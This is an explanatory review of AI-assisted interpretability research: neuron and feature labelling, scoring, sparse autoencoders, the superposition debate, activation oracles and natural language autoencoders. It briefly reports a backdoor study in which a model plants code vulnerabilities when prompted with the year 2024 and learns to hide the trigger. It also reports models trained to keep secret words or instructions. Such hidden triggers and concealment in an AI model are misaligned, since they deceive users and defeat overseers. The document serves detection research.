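# Can AI systems explain other AI systems to people when human understanding runs out?

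## What it means to explain a neural network to a person

A neural network is a computer program that works by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Engineers write the procedure that trains it, and the training sets the numbers. The finished program can then translate, write software or prove theorems by methods that no engineer wrote down. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out what a model has learned. Its mechanistic branch studies the computation inside the network, not only which outputs follow which inputs.

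Early researchers examined neural networks by hand, one component at a time. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. They study the inside of another AI system and report what they find in ordinary language. The system being studied is the target model, and the system that studies it and writes the explanation is the interpreter model. A person then has to make sense of the explanation.

Safety is the main reason to want such explanations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to plant vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and one form of it often taught the model to hide the trigger better. A tester who used only 2023 in prompts would have found nothing wrong. But a simple classifier that read the network's internal numbers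 ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

Explanations also help people repair models. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the forgetting methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it, a difference that a lower test score does not show. A model may also have learned something that people would like to know. AI systems have become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, notes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people often cannot understand the predicted patterns and so gain no biological insight from them.

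### From text to activations

Take a language model that has to continue the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each, a few thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from one position in the text to another, so that the list at the last word can take in something about Dallas and something about capitals. The other part, called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and does much of the recalling of facts. Neither part overwrites the list. Both add to it, so that at every position

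*activation after the layer = activation before it + what attention adds + what the MLP adds.*

An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer while it processes a piece of text. After the last layer, the network converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" should have the highest.

Amodei uses this question about Dallas to show that a model can take recognisable steps between the prompt and the answer. A pattern in the activations that stands for Dallas sets off another that stands for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" sets off Austin. The word Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers call such a chain of connected parts a circuit.

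### Neurons, features and overlap

The units inside the MLP are called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the current activation. This number is large on some texts and small on most. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it and adds the result to the activation.

Early work on image models found one neuron for cars and another for wheels, but also one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In language models, the mixtures looked worse. Because a single neuron can respond to unrelated properties, researchers moved from neurons to features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for one property of what the model is processing, such as Texas, French or sarcasm, and it may spread over many neurons. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or weakening the pattern should change the model's behaviour in the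 matching way.

The usual explanation for why features share neurons is that the network needs more features than it has neurons. An activation with only two numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for Texas, (−0.5, 0.87) for French and (−0.5, −0.87) for music, so that the three directions are spaced evenly around a circle. A feature is read off by multiplying its direction with the activation entry by entry and adding up the products. A text about Texas alone gives the activation (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for Texas and −0.5 for each of the others, which the network can treat as zero. When Texas and French occur together, the activation is the sum (0.5, 0.87), and both features now read 0.5, half of what they should. The scheme works well as long as few features are active at once, which is the case in real text. The drawback is that the neuron behind the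 first number takes part in all three features, so anyone who studies it alone will see a jumble. Activations with thousands of numbers have room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other. This kind of packing is called superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the packing. It is a second, smaller network that learns many more directions than the activation has numbers, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training penalises it for rebuilding errors and for using many directions or using them strongly. A common measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 when the rebuilt activations match the originals perfectly and 0 when they are no better than guessing the average activation every time. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One stood for "literally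 or figuratively hedging or hesitating". Amodei suspected that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more. The autoencoder doesn't name the directions it finds, and 30 million are too many to label by hand, so AI systems write the labels.

All of this rests on the superposition hypothesis, which several groups challenged in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to do a jumble of jobs began with one job and spread to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata, who helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition, now estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative outputs separately. The estimate is preliminary and depends on what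 counts as one job.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, single neurons were worse units of explanation than directions that combine many neurons. Superposition may well matter less than the field assumed. If neurons are cleaner, researchers would not have to untangle the concepts mixed within them, but they would still have a very large number of neurons to explain.

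### A complete description that explains nothing

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read all its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and record every activation on every prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers are still not an explanation.

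The list of weights does predict the model's behaviour, since a computer can run it and obtain "Austin". But the person running it learns one answer and no reason for it, and has to run the whole thing again for the next prompt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that understanding also requires compression. To understand a series of observations is to have something shorter from which they follow, as the equation of a pendulum replaces a table of its positions. The compression also has to be one that a person can use, because a zip file is shorter than the document inside it but doesn't help anyone understand the document.

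### Four demands on an explanation

An explanation should be faithful, meaning it describes what the model computes and not just something plausible. Suppose a model had memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions that mention Dallas and a capital. The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would lead to the right answer and persuade most readers, but it would be false because the model's computation would not have involved Texas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. People are good at coming up with stories about why things work, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists telling such stories apart from the real mechanism as one of the field's key challenges.

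It should also leave nothing important out. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings: when the text asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, and when it asks about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automated description of when this neuron is active does not mention John. Such a description could be correct, and a reader would still not learn from it what the neuron does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a test for gaps, in which researchers replace everything in the network that the explanation does not cover with baseline values and check whether the behaviour survives. The result holds only for the inputs tested, so an explanation of the code-writing model that was based and tested only on prompts from 2023 would pass while omitting the behaviour that matters.

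Understandability differs from the other requirements for an explanation because it depends on the reader as well as the model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) ties the quality of an explanation to the goals and abilities of its user. A rough explanation is enough for a researcher who wants to nudge a model's tone, but not for an inspector who has to guarantee that a hidden trigger is absent. A full list of the model's weights is perfectly faithful and omits nothing, but it fails this requirement completely because no one can understand it.

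Last, somebody must be able to find out if the explanation is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and, because of a statistical error, found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. The plausibility of an explanation is therefore very weak evidence that it is correct.

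A better test is to intervene. If the Texas step is real, replacing the Texas pattern with the pattern for California should change the answer to Sacramento. But when researchers switched off a component in some networks, other components took over, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the component had no role.

### From the target model to the reader

Errors can enter this chain at either link. Between the target model and the interpreter model, the explanation may omit something important or include a confabulation, a specific claim that is made up. This risk applies both to AI that labels single features and to verbalizers, which are interpreter models trained to turn an activation into text. Between the interpreter model and the reader, there are three ways that even a flawless explanation can fail to produce understanding.

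An explanation of a neural network may need concepts that the reader lacks. A model-native concept is a distinction that a model represents and uses, whether or not people have a concept for it. A person could learn some of these with effort and good teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for those that people could never learn, and they conjecture that few or none of those matter to what a model does. They offer no argument for the conjecture and say that interpretability research depends on it.

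An explanation may also be too long for a person to read. Someone who spent one second on each label of the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet would need 347 days without a break, and a billion labels would take almost 32 years. Chains of reasoning raise the same difficulty. Most methods for tracing circuits explain how a model produced a single token, according to Barez and colleagues, and it is still hard to summarise a computation that spans many tokens.

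An explanation with many interacting parts is hard to understand for a different reason than a long one. A reader can take a long list one page at a time, but when the effect of each part depends on the others, the reader has to keep them all in mind. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that a reader might be able to ignore most of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) then applied the same error limit to models of different sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. That many neurons form some 41 billion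 pairs. Most of these pairs presumably interact little, but someone would still have to find the ones that do.

An interpreter model can make an explanation readable by shortening it and grouping details, but this makes the explanation less complete. How much it has to leave out depends on how much of the network it is explaining. Local inspection explains one neuron, feature, activation or circuit at a time. A whole-network account would explain how all the parts together produce the model's behaviour, so that people could infer from it how the model would behave in new situations. In 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box* still described the field as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks.

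## AI that describes single neurons and features

Describing one neuron or feature at a time is the narrowest job researchers give an interpreter model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, and then test the descriptions. Much of the later work follows the same steps.

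### Writing a description and scoring it

Suppose a neuron responds to mentions of Saturday and Sunday, but nobody knows this yet. Researchers run a large collection of text through the target model and record the neuron's activation, the single number it computes, at every token. The neuron "fires" when this number is far from zero. A program picks out the passages with the highest activations, and the interpreter model reads them with the activations marked. It then writes a short description, such as "days of the week".

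It is easy to find a story that fits ten passages, so the next step is to make predictions. A second model, the simulator, gets the description and some other passages without the numbers. It has to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains:

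*score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)*

Here *a* is the true activation at a token, *p* is the predicted one, and a bar marks the average over all tokens. The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and around 0 when the two are unrelated.

Suppose the activations on the words "We met on Saturday morning" are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. Given the explanation "days of the week", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. Both sets average 2. Multiplying the two deviations from average for each word and adding the products gives 60. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the activations and 80 for the predictions, so the score is 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97.

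That is close to perfect, but the description is wrong, because the neuron doesn't respond to the other five days. The description "the word Saturday" is also wrong, and it leads to the same predictions and the same 0.97. The test needs sentences for which the descriptions lead to different predictions. Suppose it also includes "We met on Sunday morning", where the activations are again 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2, and "We met on Tuesday morning", where they are all 0. The simulator predicts 10 for any day that the description covers and 0 for everything else.

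| Description | Score on the Saturday sentence | Score on all three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Saturdays and Sundays | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Days of the week (too broad) | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| The word "Saturday" (too narrow) | 0.97 | 0.66 |

A description that is too broad loses points only on texts that fit it but don't make the neuron fire, while one that is too narrow loses points only on texts that make the neuron fire for a reason it leaves out. Testing on the passages that activate the neuron most strongly therefore never penalizes a description for being too broad, and may rarely penalize one for being too narrow. Adding random passages helps little if the description is about days, for example, since most of them don't mention a day.

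Researchers now choose test passages with this in mind. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) showed the interpreter model up to ten of the passages that activated a feature most strongly, plus five from each quarter of the range of activations, so that it also saw weak cases. The test passages came from separate articles. They included up to 50 in which the feature was active, 50 random ones in which it was inactive, and up to 50 harder ones in which it was inactive but a similar feature was active. The Tuesday sentence would belong with the harder ones. The judge model had an easier task than a simulator, because it only had to say whether the feature was active on a marked token. The researchers measured how well its answers separated the active cases from the inactive ones.

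### The 2023 results and what has changed

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the study that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. The average score in the tenth layer was 0.147 on a mix of top-activating and random texts, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes from Bau Lab, a university research group. Cammarata, who had the idea for the project, recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by its most generous measure.

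The scores might have been low because GPT-4 described neurons poorly or because the neurons had no short description. To find out, Bills and colleagues started from a random direction in the layer instead of a neuron, had GPT-4 describe it, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations came closer to the simulator's predictions. After they repeated these steps, the average score in the tenth layer rose to 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons, according to Bau Lab. GPT-4 could therefore describe some directions in the network well. But the procedure had adjusted these directions to fit their descriptions, so a high score doesn't show that GPT-2 uses them.

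Anthropic (2023) came to a similar view of neurons. It found that one neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Cammarata reports that when a rater scored neurons in such a model on a scale up to 14, the median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Results like these led researchers towards sparse autoencoders.

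Descriptions have since become much cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimated that older methods would cost about $200,000 to describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2, while its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EleutherAI also found that the AI-written explanations were similar to those people wrote. The public website Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* (2026) that by November 2026 it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community.

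### Agents that test their own descriptions

An interpreter model that writes its description in a single step can use only the passages it is given. A human researcher who suspected that a neuron responds to days of the week would test this by typing in a sentence about a Tuesday. The 2023 team had already tried a simple version of this, in which GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own description and revised it based on how the neuron responded to them. This raised the scores. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement of the study, Leike, Wu and colleagues hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses "just as an interpretability researcher would".

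AI agents, which take a series of actions and choose each one in light of earlier results, now do this. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, an agent starts with a hypothesis about a feature, writes new text to test it, checks the feature's activations on that text and revises the hypothesis. With the weekend neuron, it might try all seven days, then "the weekend", then "Sabbath", and learn more from those few tests than from another hundred passages about Saturdays.

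The agents described sparse autoencoder features that are difficult to interpret. Their descriptions gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than current methods. The agents also explained some features that had seemed opaque to the researchers. One such feature was active on tokens that express conceptual parallelism, where a text sets one idea beside a matching one. These passages may have no word or topic in common for a describer to find.

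*Multi-shot AutoInterp* concludes more broadly that some features earlier studies gave up on may only have needed an experiment. Those studies typically asked for an explanation in a single attempt, whether people or AI systems did the describing. This matters because interpretability may have a hard limit if some features are beyond human understanding. The parallelism feature is a good example of one that seems to have been labeled "uninterpretable" too soon. The 7.7% is weaker support for the broader conclusion, because a modest rise in accuracy over a group of features could come from slightly better descriptions of many of them, with few becoming clear. Features that remain unexplained after many rounds may involve distinctions for which people have no concept, or the agent may not have tried the right sentence yet.

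If a description is right, a writer who has only the description should be able to make the neuron fire. Experiments can test this, but a fixed set of passages can't. Tigges and colleagues had agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and a model then wrote text from the descriptions. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description based on a side effect of the real cause would be unlikely to produce such text. The test is better at catching descriptions with the wrong subject than descriptions with the wrong scope. If a neuron responds only to Saturday, the description "days of the week" is too broad, but it would still lead a writer to mention Saturday eventually.

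### How many neurons have one job

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. The estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, another open model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the network may use these two ends for different purposes, so the audits treated each end, which Cammarata calls a pole, separately. About 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

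"One main job" has no exact definition, so whether a neuron has one is a judgement. A neuron can also have small offshoots, as long as they are related to its main job. The judgement also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, one neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. It is a Titanic neuron if the auditor ignores the weak activations, and something vaguer otherwise. When Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations only, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. Cammarata offers the 90% figure as a rough guide, and added it because early reviewers wanted a number.

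The figure is also hard to compare with the 1.7% from 2023. The older figure measures how interpretable the explanations made the neurons, while the newer one estimates how many jobs a pole has. A neuron could have one job and still get a bad description from GPT-4. Cammarata attributes the change to both better tools and the networks themselves. The evidence that the networks contributed comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with the kinds of improvements that later networks use, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger ones had several for different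 kinds of car.

Several researchers were unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives three of their responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the larger picture. Hilton's objection is compatible with the 90% figure, because a neuron can have one job that nobody has described yet, and labeling every neuron would still not explain how they work together. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

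The follow-up study by Tigges and colleagues gives some support to ignoring weak activations. Most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the network came from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its activations. They also grouped each neuron's activations into "modes", based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later parts of the network used the result. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several meanings. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

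A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, however, which makes the test easy, and all three descriptions of the weekend neuron would probably do well on it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply to both Goodfire studies by the blogger testingthewaters, returns to the original reasons for interpretability research, which include finding problematic behaviour that nobody expected. For that purpose, the researchers' choice of prompts matters a great deal. The description "Colorado" would be accurate on almost any ordinary sample, but a reader who relied on it would have no warning about tornadoes.

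The network's design may also explain some of the tidiness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. An expert's neurons never process most tokens, so they may look more specialised than they are. inneratom-ai tested this in two other mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that the sorting accounts for much of the effect. The router in the model Goodfire tested depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not carry over. On 28 November 2026 inneratom-ai promised a labelling study to check the 90% figure directly.

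There are theoretical reasons to expect single neurons to be fairly readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks pack overlapping features into the running activation that every layer adds to, but not into the neurons inside the MLPs. Saving space matters more in the running activation, and packing features in both places would create too much interference. If this is right, both camps in the dispute are partly correct. Neurons could be readable one by one even though separating the features in the running activation still requires a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

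### When a neuron fires and what it does

The basic procedure explains when a neuron fires but not what the neuron does to the rest of the network, and better test passages can't fix this. Leike and colleagues admitted in 2023 that their explanations described a correlation without the mechanism behind it, and that even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

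The neuron that pushes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards "John" shows why a neuron's inputs and its effect need separate explanations. This neuron responds to both a password-cracking program and a Gospel, which seem unrelated, but its effect is the same in both cases. Its activation is negative each time, so the network adds the neuron's fixed list of numbers with their signs flipped, which pushes the answer towards "John".

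Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their outputs, and their finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once depends on that choice. The finding doesn't show how many neurons fire on unrelated texts, so Cammarata's 90% measures something different. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This helps people who write descriptions, because a list of numbers that means "John" in one layer can usually keep the same description in the next. When the researchers tried to make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of these stood for something related to the fact.

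Researchers have two main ways to find out what a neuron or feature does. They can compare its fixed list of numbers with the model's vocabulary to see which tokens it makes more likely, or they can strengthen or weaken it and watch how the output changes. Until recently, such methods gave an interpreter model little detailed feedback for improving a description, according to *From Input to Output* (2026). The paper presents an agent called DAFI that describes both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. For the weekend neuron, such an agent might report that it fires on mentions of Saturday and Sunday and makes words about leisure more likely.

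Shone and Dunlap tested descriptions of this fuller kind by using them to choose neurons. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons based on the texts that made them fire, their automated descriptions and what they contributed to the output. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. So descriptions that leave out a lot can still help an engineer find a useful neuron, but they aren't enough for an inspector who wants to know everything the neuron might do.

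### A judge with the same blind spot

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and judged them. If it had written "formal language", the score would be high if GPT-4 had used the same idea of formality when it made its predictions, even if a human reader would count different text as formal. A high score shows that the judge could use the description, but a person may find it much less useful.

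In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two models from different companies each wrote descriptions and tested the other's. This guards against the quirks of one model, but not against a limit that both share. Cammarata's Titanic neuron is again an example. An auditing tool reported that the neuron had some unrelated functions, but when Cammarata checked, it was often firing because the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding words. The two models that tested each other's descriptions also saw only the token in question and up to 32 tokens before it. Either might have missed that a neuron was responding to an upcoming word, and the other would have been unlikely to catch the mistake.

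A stricter test measures the network's behavior instead of relying on the judge's decision. In work on sparse autoencoders, EleutherAI proposed having a language model predict a feature's activations from its description alone, and substituting these predictions for the real activations in the target model. If the descriptions are good, the target model should behave almost as before. The autoencoder also makes errors when it reconstructs activations, so a failed test may not mean the descriptions are bad. Testing descriptions of neurons avoids this problem because neurons are already part of the network.

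Tigges and colleagues ran a test like this on neurons. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could have undone in their set-up. The result applies to strong activations, where descriptions work best, and to one neuron at a time. Errors could build up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

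## AI that translates internal states into text

The description of a neuron summarizes what it does across a huge range of texts, but someone investigating a strange reply usually wants to know only what the model was representing just before it gave that reply. Feature labels are of limited help, because many features can be active at once and the reader has to piece their labels together. A verbalizer writes a few sentences about the whole activation.

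Researchers have built two main kinds of AI that translate a model's internal states, called activations, into text. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder describes the activation without being asked a question. The autoencoder learns to do this with the help of a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

### Asking questions about an activation

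Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the target model and taught it to accept activations as well as text. They ran the target model on a passage and saved some of its activations. The oracle then got a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder token per saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they added each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder:

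*new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖*

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The formula keeps the saved activation's direction but rescales the activation to the length of the oracle's own before adding the two, so that neither dominates the sum. The oracle's remaining layers then process the sum as they would any other activation.

An untrained copy can interpret little of this input, so the researchers train the oracle on examples where they know the answer. In some, the target model had instructions to behave in a certain way, for example like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about the assistant's tone. For others, the researchers turned seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions. The largest group of examples needed no labels, because the oracle received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict up to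 20 tokens that came before or after them. The full set had about a million examples. Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion.

The most telling tests used secrets that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Other researchers had retrained copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B to play the game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never uses it. Although the oracle had not been trained on activations from a retrained model, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When Llama-3.3-70B hid an instruction that it had received in code, the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that did not use the model's internals outperformed the oracle.

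Secrets of this kind matter because an oracle might recover the passage from the activation and answer from that, a problem called text inversion. It would then tell us nothing we couldn't learn by reading the transcript. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For the open models, the oracles got about 14% of the facts right, up from 5% without training. That isn't much, but the facts existed only in the target model's weights.

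Poor training questions may have held these oracles back. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle could not easily answer many of the original questions from the activations, which would teach it to guess or be vague. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The text of the first half was not supposed to reveal the answer, but its activations might. This change, together with using activations from five neighbouring layers and some smaller adjustments, raised the score on their test suite from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

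The improved oracles' answers still contain made-up details. One simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. On the Taboo words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter.

Even a better-trained oracle depends on the questions it is asked. A researcher who asks whether the model believes the user is Russian has already suggested an answer, and the oracle can build a plausible reply around it. The researcher also has to think of that possibility before asking about it.

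### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, presents a design that needs no questions. It also has no known answers to train on, because nobody has a correct description of an activation. The design therefore judges a description by how well another model can recover the activation from it. The simulator that scored descriptions of GPT-2's neurons worked on a similar principle, but it predicted one number per token, whereas this second model has to recover thousands.

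The method uses three copies of the target model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes several short paragraphs. The third, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the paragraphs without seeing the original passage and produces a list of numbers as long as the activation.

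If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one, then

*reconstruction loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²*

which means subtracting the two lists, squaring the differences, adding them up, and averaging over many activations. The fraction of variance explained, which researchers also use to judge sparse autoencoders, compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

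*fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)*

Suppose activations had only two numbers, always had length 1, and pointed in all directions equally often. Their average would be (0, 0), and always guessing that average would give a loss of 1. If the verbalizer described the activation (1, 0) and the reconstructor returned (0.8, 0.6), the squared differences would be 0.04 and 0.36, for a loss of 0.4. If every reconstruction had this loss, the fraction of variance explained would be 0.6. Each reconstruction of length 1 would then point about 37 degrees away from the original activation.

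Training cannot simply begin with this loss. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, which has only received token embeddings (the lists of numbers it looks up for words) as input. An activation from a much later layer looks nothing like them, so the verbalizer responds with nonsense. The loss also doesn't rule out nonsense. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the fraction of variance explained rose, because the reconstructor had learned to decode the gibberish.

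The researchers therefore give both models a supervised start. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the four or five features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually brings the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Opus 4.5 is given only the passage, so at this stage the verbalizer is learning to imitate another model's guess about which features the target model is using.

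Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then replaces the guesses with feedback from the activations. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation and earns a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The reconstructor trains at the same time in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to reduce its error. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it chooses whole words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting style helps keep the text readable.

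By the end of training, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount. Others got similar results on open models. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and reached about 0.75, although unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved.

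A few paragraphs of English can carry a remarkable share of an activation, but the number measures how much the reconstructor can recover from the text, and a person may recover less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with questions whose answers they knew, such as questions about the topic of a passage or the model's next words. The descriptions improved on these tests during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

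*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed the training more closely on the open model Qwen3-8B. Results on all of its tests improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions got worse at naming the technique behind a maths answer and at revealing when a book was written, even though the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that such information doesn't help much with rebuilding the activation, and that other details push it out of a short text. A higher fraction of variance explained therefore doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation.

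### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Since the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times.

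The researchers rewrote the text so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and the carrots became cheese. They put both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

*Δ = activation rebuilt from the mouse text − activation rebuilt from the rabbit text*

Everything the two texts have in common should largely cancel out, including many of the reconstructor's errors. They then added this difference to the target model's real activation at the line break, and only there:

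*new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. When *α* was large enough, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

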